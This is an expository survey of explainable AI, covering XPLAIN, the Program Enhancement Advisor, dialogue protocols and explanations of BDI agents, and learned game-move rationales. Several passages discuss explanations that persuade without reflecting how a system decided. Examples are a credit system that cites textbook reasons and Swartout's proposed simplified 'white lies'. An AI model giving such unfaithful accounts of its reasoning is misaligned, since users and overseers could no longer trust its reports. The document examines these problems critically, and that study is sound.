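
### The thyroid mistake

Building the record also exposed an error in the old Advisor. The program had treated myxoedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis, and it set a reduction factor of 0.67 for patients who had the disease.

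When Swartout tried to fit myxoedema into the domain model, it did not meet the condition that its effects add to those of the other sensitivities. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxoedema makes digitalis build up in the body by slowing its removal through the kidneys. It does not make the heart more sensitive, so it belonged in the part of the program that estimated how fast the patient excreted the drug.

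The old program could print an accurate account of how its code had handled a patient with myxoedema, including the figure 0.67, but a reader who didn't already know the medicine could not have found the mistake. If the explanation had included the supposed reason, a cardiologist could have objected to it.

### What XPLAIN could not explain

XPLAIN did not address the third kind of question from the 1979 trials. To clear up what "stable" means, a system needs some model of how the user understands the word and how that differs from the system's own meaning. Swartout acknowledges the omission only briefly, but it may matter more than that suggests, because a doctor who misunderstands the question about the kidneys enters the wrong answer, and XPLAIN would then justify a dose based on wrong information about the patient. His later work with Johanna Moore explored dialogue with users further.

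The record also didn't explain amounts. In one example the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. XPLAIN could display this formula and explain why the dose went down. But the causal arrows had no numbers, and XPLAIN prompted the developer for any numerical weights the program needed. The domain model doesn't explain why the factor is 0.8 when the old program had used 0.75, just as the hospital robot's log didn't explain its limit of half a metre.

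XPLAIN could not explain some of its medical reasoning because Swartout had classed it as a computer matter. For example, the Writer checked that the effects of low potassium and high calcium add together before it allowed two reductions. A doctor might well want to know about that check, and Swartout lists the failure to explain such conditions among the things to fix.

It also could not indicate how much a recommendation mattered. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the Advisor recommends waiting three hours before giving a dose of digitalis. Following this literally would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. A human consultant would mention that a few hours either way make little difference, because digitalis stays in the body for a long time.

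Swartout also wanted XPLAIN to tell what he calls "white lies". The old Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version used a sliding scale. He suggested keeping the old version so that XPLAIN could give users a simple account first and then correct it. This was a careful proposal, because the system would have a record of how the simple account differed from the truth. The same record would help explain to a returning doctor why the reduction was smaller than last time.

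The 1983 paper shows the old and new explanations side by side but reports no trial of the new ones with doctors. Swartout had also not finished rebuilding the Advisor. For instance, it could not yet assess whether the drug was helping the patient, though he expected no major difficulty in adding this.

### Programs that learn from data

XPLAIN could justify a program only if the Writer had built it from explicit goals. Developers could write parts by hand, but XPLAIN could only translate the code for those parts into English, as the old Advisor did. Swartout also considered analysing a finished program to reconstruct the principles behind it, which might work for any program. But the analyser would need a domain model and principles about as large as XPLAIN's, and its reconstruction would be a guess, because the same code can be written for different reasons.

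That difficulty has become more important. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) traces the field's move from expert systems, whose rules made them explainable, to deep learning from large volumes of data. A digitalis program trained on hospital records might learn to recommend less of the drug when potassium is low because the doctors in the records did so. Their reason would not be in the data, and no step in the training would correspond to the arrow from potassium to automaticity. The program might equally be responding to something that tends to accompany low potassium, such as another drug the patient was taking.

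The developers of such a program could still record their design rationale, and probably should. It would cover their choice of data, what they trained the program to predict and which errors they tried to avoid. This would explain why the program was built as it was, but not why it lowers a particular dose. Someone could also attach a paragraph about automaticity to the program's recommendation. The paragraph would be medically sound and a fair justification of the dose, but a doctor could not infer from it that the program would behave sensibly with the next patient. That inference was reasonable with XPLAIN, because the causal link given in the explanation had also been used to generate the code.

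### Which explanations persuade, and which help

Justifications take more work to produce than traces, so it matters whether users benefit from them. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared traces, justifications and strategic explanations like NEOMYCIN's in a laboratory experiment. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs about its conclusions the most.

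This supports Swartout's view that users want to know why a program's actions are reasonable. But it is one experiment with twenty people from one profession, and it measured acceptance, not whether decisions improved. A justification that persuades auditors to accept bad advice increases over-reliance. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, the consequences are serious and nobody can readily check the answer. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would also do the most damage in those fields. Because the system was a simulation, the experiment could not show whether it matters to users that a justification comes from a real record.

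The way advice is explained can also affect whether people accept it, even when the advice stays the same. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system), gave 116 business students 30 graphs with a forecast for each, and asked them for their own final forecasts. Everyone received the same forecasts, but the explanations were either short or long and either confident or hesitant in tone. Students stayed closer to the given forecast ranges when the explanation was long and when it sounded confident.

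In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993), Jasbir Dhaliwal measured the accuracy of financial judgements that 80 novices and experts made with the help of an expert system. Their judgements became more accurate when they used "why" explanations after seeing the system's conclusion. In this literature, "why" explanations are justifications, unlike the answers to MYCIN's WHY command. Subjects who used explanations more at this stage did not rate the system as more useful. Those who made more use of explanations given before the conclusion found them more useful, but their judgements were no more accurate. Subjects could decide how many explanations to read, so part of the gain in accuracy may be due to careful people reading more of them.

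## The Program Enhancement Advisor: answering follow-up questions

XPLAIN could explain that low potassium increases automaticity, but a doctor who had never heard of automaticity would have needed a different answer. Most expert systems of the period could present each explanation in only one way, so they had no alternative for a user who did not understand it. Paris calls such explanations "one-shot" in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a project that continued Swartout's work.

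From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, Swartout, Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris worked on systems that could try another explanation when the first one failed. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) argues that explaining requires a dialogue in which the user's reactions guide what the system explains next. Even a well-chosen explanation can fail, and to repair it, the system needs a record of what the explanation was meant to convey.

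### Why good explanations fail

The group based this argument partly on recordings of people giving advice. *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, by Moore and Paris, reproduces one in which a student cannot write a C procedure that swaps two values. The teaching assistant explains that C is "call-by-value" and defines the term as meaning that a procedure works on copies of the values it receives. When the student then asks what call-by-value is, the teaching assistant gives an example instead of repeating the definition. A variable with the value 3 is passed to a procedure that adds one to it. The copy becomes 4, and the original is still 3.

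Moore and Paris think the definition was the right thing to try first. A general statement covers many cases at once, while an example leaves the listener to work out the general rule. When the definition failed, the assistant could recover because she knew what she had been trying to explain and how.

The alternative to answering follow-up questions is to know the user well enough that the first explanation succeeds. In *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of the field, Gilbert (1989) considered an accurate model of an individual user's interests and goals "a very long way from being realized", partly because a typical session with a computer reveals so little about the person. A system that can respond to "I don't understand" can start from a poor guess about the user.

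### From a goal to a paragraph

The Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA) recommended changes to Common Lisp programs. The user supplied a program and chose what to improve, such as its readability or maintainability. PEA suggested improvements in style without analysing what the program was for.

In the group's standard example, PEA recommends replacing `(SETQ X 1)` with `(SETF X 1)`. Both instructions store the value 1 in the variable X. SETQ can store values only in simple variables, while SETF can also store them in other places, such as one half of a pair. PEA's knowledge includes the principle that replacing an instruction with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain. Paris concedes that some programmers would disagree about this example, and sees that as a reason to show them the rationale.

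Like XPLAIN, PEA's framework derived the advisor from domain facts and general principles, and recorded the derivation. It also kept an execution trace. The new part was a text planner, which selected what to tell the user.

The planner started from a communicative goal, which describes a state that the system should bring about in the user's mind. Here the goal was that the user should intend to replace SETQ with SETF. To achieve it, the planner looked for a plan operator, a rule with four parts:

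- Effect: the goal that the operator can achieve.
- Constraints: what should be true for it to work, for instance that the user shares a certain aim.
- Nucleus: the essential step.
- Satellites: further steps that support the nucleus, some of them optional.

The operator for this goal had "recommend the replacement" as its nucleus, which produced PEA's first sentence. It also had two optional satellites: making sure that the user could carry out the change, and persuading her to do it. The planner skipped the first because its model of the user showed that she could make the change. The second became a new goal.

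One operator for persuading a user to do something connected the action with a goal the user already had. The planner searched the advisor's own reasoning and found six goals that the replacement served, from applying this change up to improving the program in general. It chose the most specific goal that the user was known to share, which was making the program easier to maintain. A more specialised operator then called for a comparison of the two instructions. SETQ and SETF differ in many ways, but the planner mentioned only their generality because the other differences didn't matter for this goal.

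The comparison introduced the term "generalized variable", which was not on the list of concepts the user knew. The planner therefore added another goal, to make her know the term, and achieved it with a definition: a storage location that an access function can name. Planning ended when every goal had led to something PEA could express directly, such as a recommendation or a statement of fact. The resulting text plan, much condensed, looks like this:

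```
GOAL: user intends to replace SETQ with SETF
  |
  |-- RECOMMEND the replacement               (sentence 1)
  |
  |-- GOAL: user is persuaded to do it
      method: show that it aids maintenance
        |
        |-- contrast SETQ with SETF           (sentences 2, 3)
              |
              |-- GOAL: user knows what a
                  generalized variable is
                  method: define it           (sentence 4)
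```

PEA stored this tree in its dialogue record and then turned it into sentences. A shorter 1989 paper with the same title, *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, lists what such a plan contains: the intended effect of each part, how the parts relate, what is in focus at each point, and any assumptions the planner made about the user. The plan also listed the operators the planner had considered but not tried.

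### Repairing the explanation

Suppose the user now asks what a generalized variable is. PEA translates the question into the goal that she should know the concept, and searches the stored plan for that goal. The goal is already attached to sentence 4, so the definition there must have failed. One of PEA's rules for recovering from a failed definition is to give examples. The user model records that she knows about the *car* and *cdr*, Lisp's names for the two halves of a pair, so PEA explains that each is a generalized variable and names the function that accesses it.

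If she instead says she sees no reason to make the change, PEA finds that it has already tried to persuade her by contrasting the two instructions, so it switches to setting out its own reasoning. It explains that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain, that replacing an instruction does this if the new one has a more general use, and that SETF has a more general use than SETQ.

To answer follow-up questions, PEA needs a record of what each sentence was meant to achieve. A list of the sentences already printed would keep it from repeating itself, but would not show which aim had failed. Moore and Paris illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that tells someone to remove a cover with a Phillips screwdriver, which is in the top drawer of the toolbox. The person cannot find the screwdriver. If the system has recorded only that it gave a fact about the screwdriver's circumstances,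 it might try another, such as when somebody bought it. If it has recorded that the fact was meant to help the person identify the screwdriver, it can mention the yellow handle.

Earlier text generators mostly worked from ready-made patterns, such as "recommend, then compare, then define". Moore and Paris complain that the reasons for the steps had been "compiled out" of these patterns, a phrase Swartout had used about ordinary program code. The pattern did not record whether a comparison was there to persuade, to define a term or to help someone tell two things apart.

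PEA needs the record even more to answer short questions. "Why?" after PEA's four sentences could be about the recommendation or the limits of SETQ, so the system has to track what it has just told the user and which part is in focus. "Huh?" names no topic, but PEA accepted it as one of ten types of question. A separate paper, *Responding to "HUH?"* (Moore, 1989), is about such vague follow-ups.

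Users had to raise objections by pointing with a mouse at the text they had not understood or accepted and choosing "Why?" from a menu, rather than typing freely. *Pointing*, a 1990 paper on this interface, explains that follow-up questions are hard for a computer to interpret because they mix references to the conversation with references to its subject. Selecting text with the mouse avoided much of this difficulty.

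### Two records for one conversation

PEA's text plan describes the explanation, while an execution trace describes the reasoning, and PEA needs both in the SETQ example. With the trace alone, it could have stated its reasoning but could not have detected that the user had already rejected one argument. The text plan made it possible to detect this but did not supply another argument. PEA also needed the design rationale, because the principle about general use came from the knowledge that the framework had used to build the advisor.

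A text plan does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because its goals describe the user's state of mind, and one of them is that the user be persuaded. Moore and Paris mention citing experts and invoking authority as other ways to persuade an unconvinced user. Either might work, but neither would explain how the advisor reached its recommendation. PEA's second attempt is more faithful because it takes its content from the advisor's reasoning.

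PEA also waited for the user to ask. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, a tutor for electrical circuits that Moore and Paris discuss, paused after every sentence to let the student choose a response from a menu. If a student asked about something EDGE planned to cover later, it could reply that it would get to that soon. EDGE handled interruptions better than PEA, but did not record why it had chosen each part of an explanation. If one part failed, it could only try explaining the whole topic a different way.

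Moore and Paris report no trial with users and do not describe what PEA did when it ran out of methods. Their evidence consists of worked examples, which show that the repairs were possible but not how often they helped.

### The moves people make

Madumal and colleagues later studied recorded explanations more systematically, collecting 398 dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and United States Supreme Court transcripts. They labelled each piece of text, for instance as a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument, and used the labels to derive a protocol describing which move can follow which.

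A dialogue usually begins with a question. The explainer can ask for clarification or give an explanation. The questioner can then accept the explanation, dispute it or ask a follow-up question. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation. The explainer concedes or replies with a counter-argument, and the two may then return to the explanation. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

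Arguments appeared in most of the conversations between people but hardly ever in those with chatbots. People also rarely checked whether an explanation had worked. An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton included an examination stage for testing the listener's understanding, but the recordings contained nothing like it except an acknowledgement. Five of the six types of dialogue most often ended with the explanation itself and no reply. Silence is therefore poor evidence that a user has understood, which is a problem for a system like PEA that waits for a complaint.

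Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing an online version of the board game *Ticket to Ride*. A software agent predicted the opponent's routes, partly from eye movements, and explained its predictions in a chat window. In one exchange, the player rejected a prediction and named El Paso as the opponent's destination. The agent conceded, adding that the opponent was now looking at El Paso. Of 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The other five broke it because people started a new move before the last one had finished, for example by opening an argument while a question was unanswered.

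That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a hidden human operator wrote the agent's messages and was told to follow the protocol, so only the players could depart from it. The protocol also covers only the order of moves, not their content, so a system could follow it perfectly while giving the same failed definition three times.

### Explaining an AI's estimate of someone's personality

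*Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026), from the University of Gothenburg, looks more closely at content. Participants rated ten pieces of music, and a statistical model estimated five personality traits from their ratings. They then chatted in pairs. One person, the operator, could see the estimates and charts showing how the model had reached them. The other had to find out the estimates and what they were based on. The 74 participants produced 35 dialogues and 779 utterances, but only 13 of the dialogues dealt with explanations of the estimates.

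Operators often cited a fact about the person and left out the general rule. One told a partner that her openness score was low because she did not prefer loud, high-energy music, without adding that the model associates this preference with openness. Listeners usually filled in the rule themselves. Some operators gave the rule instead, for example that openness goes with a liking for acoustic music. One operator read out the figures for four musical preferences and told his partner that they totalled 5, although they add up to 8.1.

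Operators also corrected questions based on a mistake. When someone asked why he was neurotic, his partner pointed out that his score was minus 1.2. A system that answers such a question directly is justifying something that isn't true. MYCIN could handle a few questions of this kind, but the Gothenburg paper cites a review of 15 recent conversational systems, none of which could correct a user's false assumption.

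Some operators changed the subject when they had no answer. One was asked which ratings had lowered a score for agreeableness and replied with a definition of agreeableness. Later in the same conversation, the partner asked about his slight dislike of death metal, and the operator said she could see only the combined results, not his ratings of individual tracks. He replied that this made things a lot clearer. Her admission was useful because it truthfully told him what she could see.

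Other operators filled in the missing information with their own ideas. One linked a low neuroticism score to a partner's feelings about death metal, which the model did not take into account as such. The explanation about loud, high-energy music was also wrong because, according to the model, the woman preferred such music. She said none of the pieces had seemed loud or high-energy to her, but then accepted the explanation.

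Human conversation is only partly a good model for designers. When the researchers rewrote the dialogues as exchanges with a computer, they corrected wrong explanations, removed unprompted guesses and replaced the evasive definition with an admission that the system had no information. Their recommendations therefore reflect both what people do and what the researchers thought a system should do. The recommendations are also based on only thirteen conversations between amateurs about music, which is limited evidence for advice on, say, medical systems.

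### What language models changed

The main objection to PEA is the amount of work it needed. Someone had to enter even basic facts, such as that a replacement has an old part and a new part. The planner had more than 150 operators for its ten types of question, and programmers had to write a separate function for each kind of fact an operator might need to check. Even then, users could not go back to an earlier topic or introduce a new aim, such as making the program faster. A different subject would have needed its own domain model, although many of the operators were general enough to reuse.

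With language models, developers no longer have to do most of the work of handling language. A user can object in any words, return to an earlier point or ask for an example, and nobody has to write an operator for it. The earlier conversation is part of the model's input, so the model can work from the explanation that failed. It has no separate record of what each sentence was meant to achieve, but it can often infer this from the text, as a reader would, and that is probably enough for repairing a definition.

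They have not removed the need for a record of the reasoning. *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* warns that adding conversation to the usual methods for explaining opaque models will not necessarily produce explanations like those people give, because those methods cannot generally supply the rules that people rely on. It also describes a credit system that takes reasons from documents about lending. The system may explain that lenders prefer short loans because the borrower is more likely to repay, whether or not the model used any such reason in its decision. The paper suggests that a system could use such outside knowledge if it told the user where each reason came from.

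A language model with access to PEA's records could explain why PEA recommended SETF in whatever way the user found clearest. Without those records, it could give only a textbook reason, as the credit system does.

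## Goal-directed agents: from execution trace to short answer

MYCIN, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor and PEA gave advice, and a person decided whether to follow it. An agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself, so users mostly ask it about things it has already done.

Some agents are well suited to answering such questions because programmers write them in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The scheme comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan. In a BDI program, a belief is a stored statement about the world, which may be false. A desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan that the program has begun to carry out. These are only data structures, but their names match the way people talk about their own actions. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain their choices by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are roughly preferences.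 *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a method that builds an agent's answers from beliefs, desires and valuings.

### The coffee agent's options

Winikoff's example is an agent that has to get coffee. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card to get it. A colleague called Ann has decent free coffee in her office, but only when she is there. Coffee from the shop is good but expensive. The programmer sets out these options in a goal-plan tree, which divides a goal into smaller goals and finally into actions:

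```
get coffee (choose one)
  |
  |-- get kitchen coffee (do all, in order)
  |     needs: a staff card is available
  |     |
  |     |-- get a staff card (choose one)
  |     |     |-- fetch own card
  |     |     |     needs: agent has its own card
  |     |     |-- fetch a colleague's card
  |     |           needs: a colleague is available
  |     |-- go to the kitchen
  |     |-- make the coffee
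  |
  |-- get office coffee (do all, in order)
  |     needs: Ann is in her office
  |     |-- go to the office, get a pod, make the coffee
  |
  |-- get shop coffee (do all, in order)
        needs: agent has money
        |-- go to the shop, pay, get the coffee
```

Each action also has preconditions and effects. For example, the agent can make coffee in the kitchen only if it is there and has a card, and going to the kitchen satisfies the first condition.

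MYCIN's history tree looked similar, but it grew during a consultation and contained only the goals the program had pursued. A goal-plan tree exists before the agent acts and includes options it may never take. To explain an action, Winikoff's method combines the goal-plan tree with a trace of what the agent did and which conditions held at the time.

### From six reasons to two

Suppose Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. A user then asks why it fetched its own card.

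The method first looks for desires, which are the goals above the action in the tree. It leaves out any "choose one" goal because the option below it is more informative. For example, saying that an agent wanted kitchen coffee already implies that it wanted coffee.

Beliefs come from three places. The first is the preconditions of the action and of the actions before it, except any that an earlier action made true. An agent explaining why it got coffee at the shop would not mention being at the shop, since it had just gone there. The second is the conditions on the branches that led to the action. The third is the failed conditions that ruled out other branches.

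If another branch was still open, the method treats the branch the agent took as the preferred one.

In this case, the method finds six factors. The last column shows what happens to each one if the user instead asks, "Why did you fetch your own card rather than a colleague's?"

| Factor | Why it is in the full answer | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | It is the goal above the action | No, a colleague's card would also have served it |
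| The agent had its own card | The action requires it | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Kitchen coffee requires it | No, both actions depend on it |
| Ann was not in her office | This ruled out office coffee | No, this was a different choice |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's | A colleague's card was available | Yes |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | It had money for the shop | No, this was a different choice |

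Winikoff uses the contrast to filter out any goal or condition that applies to both actions, since it cannot explain the choice between them. The method keeps the factors from the point where the two paths separate, here "get a staff card", and ignores choices higher up. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this on Grice's maxims, since somebody who asks about this action presumably found nothing surprising in the earlier ones.

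How much the filter removes depends on where the paths separate. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than going to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules return all six factors again, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop.

If the user does not name an alternative, the method lists every action that could have come first instead of the actual one, works out the answer for each and combines them. For the staff card, the alternatives are fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop, so the combined answer has six factors too. The system can therefore give the short answer only if the user names the alternative or the system guesses it correctly.

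The answer also gives the agent's preference without the reason for it. The tree can show that the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, but not whether the designers chose that preference for security or good manners. Winikoff notes that a programmer can add each option's effects on things the agent values, which would explain some preferences more precisely. Otherwise this part of the design rationale is missing, as it was in MYCIN.

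### Testing the short answers

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, no more than five levels and up to five branches under each goal, which is similar to the tree of an earlier research agent. For every action in every tree, he compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each possible alternative. The full answers had up to about 25 factors. For full answers with more than 10 factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length, so the difference grew as the full answers got longer.

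Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from the shorter answers. He recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and received 161 responses. He discarded 30 from people who failed attention checks and 27 from people whose answers about trust were inconsistent, leaving 104 participants. About 70 per cent of them were under 35.

Each participant read six short scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about drones helping with search and rescue. One group read a full explanation of each action, another read a contrastive explanation and the third read none. Software had generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and Winikoff put them into English by hand. At the end, all participants saw both explanations for every scenario and chose the one they preferred.

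| What Winikoff measured | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Trust in the system | Higher for both the robot and the drones, by about half a point out of five |
| Feeling of understanding the system | Higher in one scenario out of six |
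| Belief that the system did the right thing | Higher in two scenarios out of six |

People's preferences seem to have depended on what the filter removed. In one scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation was that it had no mixer, while the full explanation added that it wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes. People preferred the contrastive explanation, which left out only what they already knew.

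In another scenario, people preferred the full explanation when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was only that the robot had a spatula, which answers why it didn't toss the pancake in the air. Winikoff suggests that participants had not thought of tossing as a likely alternative, and so wanted to be told that the first side was ready. People also preferred the full explanation when a drone flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the drone could not charge because it had not yet reached the station, and it left out the low battery.

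Explanations did not significantly increase trust. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. These were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation to the short one, so people's preferences are a poor guide to how an explanation will affect them. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated. He also cites a study by Frank Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Kaptein's team speculated that the explanations had told people things they already knew.

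The wording of the full explanations may also account for some of the difference in trust in the drones. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentions a task of guiding the rescuer. The contrastive explanations leave this task out.

Both systems also behaved sensibly in every scenario, so greater trust in them was justified. The study therefore cannot show whether short answers help people notice mistakes.

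None of the explanations mentioned a preference, although the method can include preferences. An earlier study, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. It also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short, and four of the six contrastive explanations in the 2026 study had only one factor.

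### Why the plan is not enough

A goal-plan tree doesn't represent repetition well. A cleaning robot may use the same plan to pick up rubbish fifty times in a day, and a plan may include a step that starts the same plan again. The plan can explain why the robot picks up rubbish in general, but not why it did so at two o'clock.

*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching a time to every factor. As the agent runs, it reports its actions, goals and beliefs to a separate program, the explainer. It also reports which plans it started, with the actual objects and places filled in. The explainer stores this as an execution trace and computes its answers from the trace, so they describe what the agent did rather than what its plans might have led it to do.

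Users and other agents ask questions by sending a message called AskWhy, which contains an action, a time and, optionally, an alternative that the agent might have taken. The explainer works out the relevant factors, and the agent returns them in a message called TellWhy as a structured list, which another program can analyse or turn into English. Both messages extend KQML, an established language for communication between software agents.

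The worked example is a robot that checks a series of locations for rubbish. When asked why the robot picked up rubbish at time 2, the explainer lists the goals the robot was pursuing, such as checking the locations and carrying the rubbish away. It also reports that the robot believed there was rubbish at its location at time 2, but not at time 1. Finally, it reports that the plan for moving to the next location was unavailable at time 2, because that plan requires there to be no rubbish. This last factor would help answer a contrastive question about why the robot did not move on.

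A user may also ask why the robot did something it never did. If the explainer does not find the action in the trace at the stated time, the rules for building an explanation do not apply. Winikoff and colleagues write that the answer should then be some form of "actually, I didn't do x at t". However, the TellWhy message contains only an empty list, and a list can also be empty because the contrast has filtered out every factor. The program that writes the English therefore needs to check the trace before denying that the robot did the action.

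AgentSpeaX similarly does not describe a chosen plan as preferred unless the program contains separate information about preferences. The prototype works with Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. Jason tries plans in the order they appear in the program and takes the first one whose conditions hold, so its choice alone does not show a preference. The explainer mentions only the earlier plans whose conditions failed. If it has no information about an action's preconditions, it leaves them out. This may make the answers less detailed, but it should keep them from being false.

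The prototype shows that a program can compute such answers, but not yet that it can do so for a running robot without help. For the cleaning example, Winikoff and colleagues translated the trace by hand into the form the explainer needs. They had built software to record traces from Jason, but not to convert them. They report no tests with users.

### Comparing two versions of events

A complete trace may go back thousands of steps, and the user is probably puzzled by only one of them. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, propose a way to find that step. They assume that the user and the agent each have a version of what happened, including the agent's beliefs, plans and actions at each moment. The two compare versions step by step until they find a difference.

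The user begins by asking why the agent did, or did not do, something at a particular time. Each type of answer leads to a different type of question:

- The explanation for an action is the plan that contained it.
- The explanation for choosing a plan is the set of beliefs that triggered it.
- The explanation for a belief is either something the agent perceived or an earlier plan that added the belief.

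At each step, the other side can agree, object or ask why. A line of questioning ends when it reaches something the agent perceived, because the cause of that lies outside the program. It also ends if one side does not know of a plan that the other mentions, or if they disagree about which plan has priority.

In Dennis and Oren's main example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint and then to a second location, where it will drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint. The user asks why it did not make the second move at time 17, and the rover asks why the user expected it to. The user names the plan for that move and the three beliefs that should have triggered it, and they compare these one at a time:

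| Belief | User's version | Rover's version |
|---|---|---|
| The rover is at the waypoint | True from time 14 | The same |
| The rover has the goal of reaching the location | True from time 11 | The same |
| The terrain is safe | True from time 6 | False from time 15 |

The user asks about the third belief, and the rover replies that at time 15 it perceived that the terrain was no longer safe, which is all the user needed to know. Hilton expects the explainer to select what to include, and the comparison achieves this because the user and the rover pass quickly over whatever they agree on.

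Dennis and Oren prove that each side always has a possible reply and that the dialogue always ends. It ends because the questions keep moving back to earlier moments, and there is a first moment. They also prove that if the two versions disagree about an action, some sequence of questions will lead to the cause of the disagreement.

These proofs assume that both sides apply the agent's rules correctly and forget nothing, which is a lot to expect of a person. The "human" in the examples was a second program, and Dennis and Oren report no study with real users. They selected the published dialogues from a large number, many of which contained seemingly pointless digressions. To reduce these, they suggest that each side ask "why" only about points where its own version differs from the other's.

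Their second example shows another gap. A robot in a place such as a nuclear waste store inspects some barrels instead of a wall. The user thinks the wall had priority, but the robot's program gives the two tasks equal priority. The dialogue ends once the user states this belief. The robot then has enough information to identify the misunderstanding, but the rules don't include a step for telling the user about it. Dennis and Oren say this would be easy to do, and it should be, but without it the user doesn't get the explanation they were waiting for.

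### One log for several readers

Even when the rover's replies identify the right step, they can be hard to understand because they contain terms from its program, such as `-safe_terrain`. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues worked on turning such records into answers for non-programmers.

When a robot adopts the goal of holding a piece of rubble, their system logs separate entries for selecting the intention, confirming that it can continue, finding an applicable plan and updating the intention. An answer to a user's question leaves out most of this and, by default, goes back only as far as the reason for choosing the plan or forming the intention. Much like typing HOW in MYCIN, clicking on part of the answer lets the user go further, for example to ask why the robot believed it was at position (5,5).

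The system produces the English using a dictionary that pairs each term in the program with a phrase. For instance, `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X". Koeman and colleagues showed some answers to the developers of a program for a drone that inspects oil rigs. The developers thought the answers would be useful to the drone's operators, but the operators did not test them. The prototype could not answer questions about why a robot had not done something.

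Different readers may need more than different words. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, use one log to produce accounts at up to three levels:

- The implementation level is for developers. It uses the concepts of the programming language, such as selecting a plan or suspending an intention.
- The design level is for software designers. It describes the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions without the details of the language.
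- The domain level is for end users. It describes what the system is doing for them, in terms of their own field.

Each level is a story of the agent's behaviour in ordinary sentences, built by grouping and translating the events of the level below. When a reader picks an event and asks for an explanation, the answer is the earlier events that caused it. For example, a self-driving car might have turned left because it received new information about traffic on the main road.

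The designers have to define what counts as a cause at each level. In the prototype, the implementation level connects an event to the nearest goal. The design level connects an event to the closest earlier event that led to it, so an action leads back to an intention and the intention to a goal. If these connections are crude, the explanations will be too, even if the log is complete.

The prototype covers only the first two levels. The domain level needs information that is not in the log and has to be collected separately, such as descriptions of what users want to do with the system. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) still leave this level for the future in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, a short summary of the work. They suggest that the approach could also apply to agents based on language models, which have no goal-plan tree.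 For now, the framework is more useful to developers than to users.

### Answers learned from people

These methods all work only if a programmer has written the agent's goals and plans. An agent that learns by trial and error has no such plans to cite. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a second program to explain such an agent's moves as a person would.

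The researchers used *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. Sixty people played it and explained their moves aloud. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the player's microphone. The researchers used the resulting 2,000-plus explanations to train a neural network to take a game state and a move and produce a sentence to accompany them. They call these sentences "rationales", meaning justifications in a human style, which are unrelated to design rationale.

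The focused version of the network received only a square of 7 by 7 cells around the frog, while the complete version received the whole board. For a move to the right, the focused version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete version's explanation was that being nearer the centre would leave more time to react to cars from either side.

In the first study, 128 people watched five short videos of moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one chosen at random from the players' explanations, and the players' explanation that the researchers considered best for that move. Participants rated how confident each explanation made them in the frog's ability, how human it seemed, how well it justified the move and how much it helped them understand the behaviour. Explanations from both versions of the network scored higher than the randomly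 chosen ones on all four ratings, though not as high as the best human ones.

In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions. The complete version gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, against 15 for the focused version. They also preferred the complete version for a robot that had made a mistake, by 46 to 17, and for one that had done something unexpected, by 45 to 18. They liked its detail and thought it showed more planning.

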